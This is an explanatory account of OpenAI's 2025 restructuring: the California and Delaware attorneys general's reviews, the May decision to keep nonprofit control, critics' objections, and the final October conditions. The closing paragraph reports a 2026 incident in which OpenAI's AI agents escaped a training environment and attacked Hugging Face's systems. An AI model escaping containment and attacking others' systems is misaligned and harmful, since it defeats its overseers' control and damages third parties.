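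OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta a fuller answer in their letter of 15 May, ten days after the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. They said the California coalition was trying to block a restructuring that OpenAI was not considering. Lovely objected in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) that the coalition had accurately described OpenAI's plan as it stood on 9 April. He was right about the timing, since the coalition wrote its petition almost four weeks before OpenAI changed course.

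The lawyers also wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds, and they again gave the reason as the lack of conventional equity, not nonprofit control. Lovely thought their claim about investors declining contradicted a press report that the October 2024 round had attracted more money than OpenAI could accept, though both could be true if enough other investors were willing.

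They maintained that the nonprofit's assets consisted "principally" of its financial stakes in the for-profit, and that OpenAI had never diverted those stakes to private purposes. They therefore treated the charity's property mainly as an investment, while Encode and the open letter's signatories considered control of the for-profit the most important thing the charity had.

### Why a valuation still mattered in May

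At the end of May, Jennings was looking for an investment bank to value OpenAI's assets independently. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, and Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) followed early on 29 May. She eventually hired Moelis.

By then OpenAI had already said that the nonprofit would stay in control, so Jennings no longer needed to determine what giving up control was worth. But the nonprofit would still exchange its financial interests in the for-profit subsidiary for shares in the PBC, and OpenAI planned to remove the caps on investors' profits, which would end the nonprofit's right to all profits above them. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Musk's bid was irrelevant to the new plan because the nonprofit would keep control. That answered the demand for a control premium but did not establish how many shares the nonprofit should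 receive for its financial interests.

The right to profits above the caps was especially hard to value. It would pay nothing until investors had received their maximum returns, and could then become enormously valuable. Its value depended on the size of the caps and the chance that OpenAI would become one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI had told the public that success would probably bring in orders of magnitude more than it owed investors and employees. An appraiser who accepted that prediction would reach a much higher figure than one who assumed ordinary growth.

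The timing suggests that Jennings did not yet have a full independent valuation when OpenAI decided to keep nonprofit control. Her staff could have argued for nonprofit control without a valuation, since that argument rested on the charity's purpose and the directors' duties, but they needed one to judge whether the exchange of shares was fair.

### What stayed confidential

Neither state conducted the review in public. In January, Bonta's office declined to tell The Markup whether OpenAI had met the deadline for its answers, saying it could not comment on "an ongoing investigation". By late April, the office would not even confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to the Associated Press. The most recent statement from Jennings quoted in the AP report was a promise from the previous autumn to protect the public's interests. The news that she was looking for a bank came from an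 unnamed source.

OpenAI's letter of 15 May became public only because Orson Aguilar, a leader of the California coalition, forwarded it to Lovely. The lawyers mentioned detailed discussions with Bonta's office but did not describe either side's offers or demands. OpenAI also did not make the details of the profit caps public. As late as November 2025, Not for Private Gain wrote that without those details, outsiders could not fully assess what the nonprofit had given up.

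## OpenAI's decision of May 2025 to keep nonprofit control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its December plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, announced the decision in a short note, which OpenAI (2025) published with a longer letter from Sam Altman to employees. Much of the plan survived. OpenAI still intended to turn the for-profit subsidiary into a PBC, issue ordinary shares and give some of them to the nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) nevertheless took the announcement to mean that the December plan was dead.

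### What changed from the December plan

The main change was that the nonprofit would control the PBC. Under the December plan, the PBC would have run the business on its own, while the nonprofit held shares and did charitable work. Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, and that at first they would probably be the same people who sat on the nonprofit's board (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). That would keep the same people in power, but it also meant they would largely be supervising themselves.

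The nonprofit's financial position changed less. OpenAI now promised that the nonprofit would be a "large shareholder", but Taylor declined to say how large. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported that it would be the largest shareholder, which went further than OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI was more open than it had been in December about the caps on investors' profits. Altman wrote that it would replace them with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He argued that the caps had made sense when it seemed one project might dominate AGI development, but not now that there were many strong competitors. If competition makes profits above the caps unlikely, the nonprofit loses little by giving up its right to them, but investors would also have lost little by keeping the caps.

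Taylor described the new plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS. That was a fair description of who would be in charge, but less accurate about the rules they would work under. The existing operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI did not say whether the PBC's charter would do the same. OpenAI also left open whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors and whether it would still govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Altman wrote that OpenAI would work out the details with the two attorneys general, Microsoft and a commission advising on the nonprofit's charitable work.

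Neither state ended its review. Jennings told WIRED that she was encouraged by the announcement and would review the new plan. O'Brien and Beaty reported that Bonta's office called its review "an ongoing matter". The Decoder (2025) was therefore wrong to say that the authorities in California and Delaware had approved the plan.

### What OpenAI and Jennings said about the cause

Taylor wrote that the board had decided to keep nonprofit control "after hearing from civic leaders" and after "constructive dialogue" with the offices of both attorneys general. Altman gave the same reasons in his letter. Neither described what the attorneys general had asked for. Taylor named Delaware first and Altman named California first, so their wording does not show which office had more influence.

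OpenAI's lawyers repeated the explanation ten days later in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), the letter they sent to Bonta on 15 May. They wrote that the board had made its decision "this month", which places it in the first five days of May. Bonta knew what his own office had told OpenAI, so the lawyers could hardly have invented its part in the decision. They could still have exaggerated it, because OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to sue and had nothing to lose by giving them credit.

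Jennings claimed a more active role once her review was over. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in its October 2025 press release that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. "Prompting" suggests that the two offices pushed for the change rather than only answering OpenAI's questions. But Jennings was describing her own success five months after the decision, and she shared the credit with Bonta.

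These statements are good evidence that both offices discussed the restructuring with OpenAI before the board decided, and that the talks influenced the result. They don't show who first proposed keeping nonprofit control, or whether Jennings threatened to sue during the talks.

On 6 May Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed Rose Chan Loui, a UCLA specialist in nonprofit law. The introduction to the episode, *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025), calls "constructive dialogue" corporate language for what was "likely a far more consequential confrontation behind closed doors". That is plausible, since Jennings had told the federal court that she might seek an injunction, but the introduction gives no evidence of a confrontation and does not attribute the idea to Chan Loui. She said there was "something to celebrate", then discussed what OpenAI still had to explain,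 above all how the nonprofit would exercise control in practice.

### Other pressures on OpenAI

Jennings's office was one of several sources of pressure on OpenAI. Its influence is hardest to separate from that of California's review, because OpenAI had to satisfy both offices and credited them together.

The critics who wrote to the attorneys general probably had some influence too, though mostly through the two offices. They supplied legal arguments and made it harder for either official to accept the December plan quietly. It is uncertain whether OpenAI meant these critics when it credited "civic leaders", since its lawyers accused the coalition of California nonprofits of "serious misconceptions" in the letter of 15 May. OpenAI could have meant the members of its own commission, appointed in April, who included Dolores Huerta, a co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Robert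 Ross, a former head of the health foundation The California Endowment. But that commission was appointed to advise on the nonprofit's charitable activities, not on who should control the business.

Musk's lawsuit also gave OpenAI reason to change the plan. Part of the suit was still heading for trial, where a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control would be easier to defend. OpenAI's lawyers were already using the new plan against the coalition, telling Bonta that the restructuring was "not a sale or a conversion".

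Musk's takeover bid may also have mattered, given the February report that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit. Not for Private Gain later pointed out that if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over the PBC's board would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. OpenAI's leaders therefore had a reason of their own to want some form of nonprofit control. Jennings may still have influenced the decision, because her review had already been running for four months when the February report appeared.

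Investor pressure does not explain the decision well, since nonprofit control did not obviously benefit investors. Altman admitted to reporters that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a fully normal company. But he said the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed, and that he still expected a large investment from SoftBank. Two days later The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Altman had said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion.

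The investors' response helps to explain why OpenAI could concede. They would get ordinary shares without profit caps, as OpenAI had said they wanted. If they had rejected nonprofit control, keeping it would have put tens of billions of dollars at risk, and OpenAI might have chosen to fight Jennings and Bonta in court. The concession seems to have cost OpenAI little of its funding.

The two attorneys general together were probably the most important outside cause of the decision. Unlike Musk and the petitioners, they had a clear right to act for the nonprofit, and OpenAI's funding deadline made any threat to sue a serious one. OpenAI also named them when it announced the decision, long before Jennings claimed any credit. Without records of the talks, it is impossible to say how much of their joint effect was due to Jennings.

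### Critics' doubts about "control"

On 12 May the organisers of the April open letter wrote to Jennings and Bonta again. The follow-up (Not for Private Gain, 2025) called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" but warned that nonprofit control could mean much less in a PBC than it did in the existing subsidiary. Because OpenAI had published so few details, the five signatories, including Michael Dorff of UCLA and Nathan Calvin of Encode, examined what Delaware law would provide by default. They assumed that the nonprofit would somehow have enough votes to choose the PBC's board.

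Under the existing structure, the nonprofit wholly owned a separate company that managed the for-profit subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board could direct the business itself. A controlling shareholder normally can't do that, because the directors run the company. The shareholder elects them, can sometimes remove them, and votes on fundamental transactions they propose. The signatories quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's observation that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form". They also cited a press report that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors.

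Even the power to fire the directors might not be enough for the nonprofit to keep control. A PBC's directors must weigh shareholders' interests, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, whether the nonprofit or the investors elected them. The directors might conclude that this duty required them to release a profitable product that the nonprofit thought contrary to the mission. The nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would face the same facts and duty, and might feel obliged to make the same choice.

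The signatories argued that Jennings and Bonta would lose power if the nonprofit did. They also doubted that shareholders would make up for that loss, because they knew of no reported case of a shareholder enforcing a PBC's public benefit since Delaware created PBCs in 2013.

The argument about replacement directors probably overstates the practical difficulty. A duty to balance several interests leaves directors a lot of discretion, so the nonprofit could look for directors who would give the mission great weight, and those directors could usually defend their decisions. The nonprofit would also own enough shares to sue. But the signatories were right that the change would weaken public enforcement. Directors who are allowed but not required to put the mission first break no law when they choose not to, so an attorney general would have little basis for a lawsuit.

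They asked Jennings and Bonta to make OpenAI state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that its directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission. They also wanted a way to enforce that duty. OpenAI could either give the nonprofit at least the powers it held under the existing operating agreement, including the power to fire directors and executives, or set up another form of equally independent oversight. Delaware law lets a company include such provisions in its certificate, so Jennings could ask for them without a change in the law.

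OpenAI's lawyers answered part of the objection three days later, in their response to the California coalition's petition. They told Bonta that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission or to sell the company. These powers went well beyond what a large shareholder would have by default.

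However, OpenAI confirmed the critics' fears about the directors' duty. Its lawyers wrote that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests" and presented this as an advantage because it would make the company accountable to investors. They said the PBC would share the nonprofit's mission but did not promise that the mission would prevail when it conflicted with profit. They also wrote that details remained to be determined, so Jennings and Bonta still had much to negotiate.

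### What became of the promise

In September, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) supplied the missing financial figure, putting the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion. When OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion. That was 26% of the company, so the nonprofit's control had to come from special powers rather than its shareholding.

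Jennings issued her statement of no objection the same day, on conditions that made the May promise much more specific. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit had one year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the PBC's board.

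The conditions met the critics' main demand on safety, but on other matters the directors could still weigh the mission against profit. Not for Private Gain judged the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. It noted that shareholders could also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Its larger concern was the overlap between the boards, which then had the same members with one exception. If those directors put the PBC first, it argued, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless".

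On 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board, meeting the requirement for a second separate director. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the restructuring, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

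An incident that became public in July 2026 tested the safety conditions. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported that Bonta opened an investigation in September and later served a subpoena. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's department had also served an investigative subpoena. A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding of wrongdoing, and the department does not appear to have announced any findings by early December.
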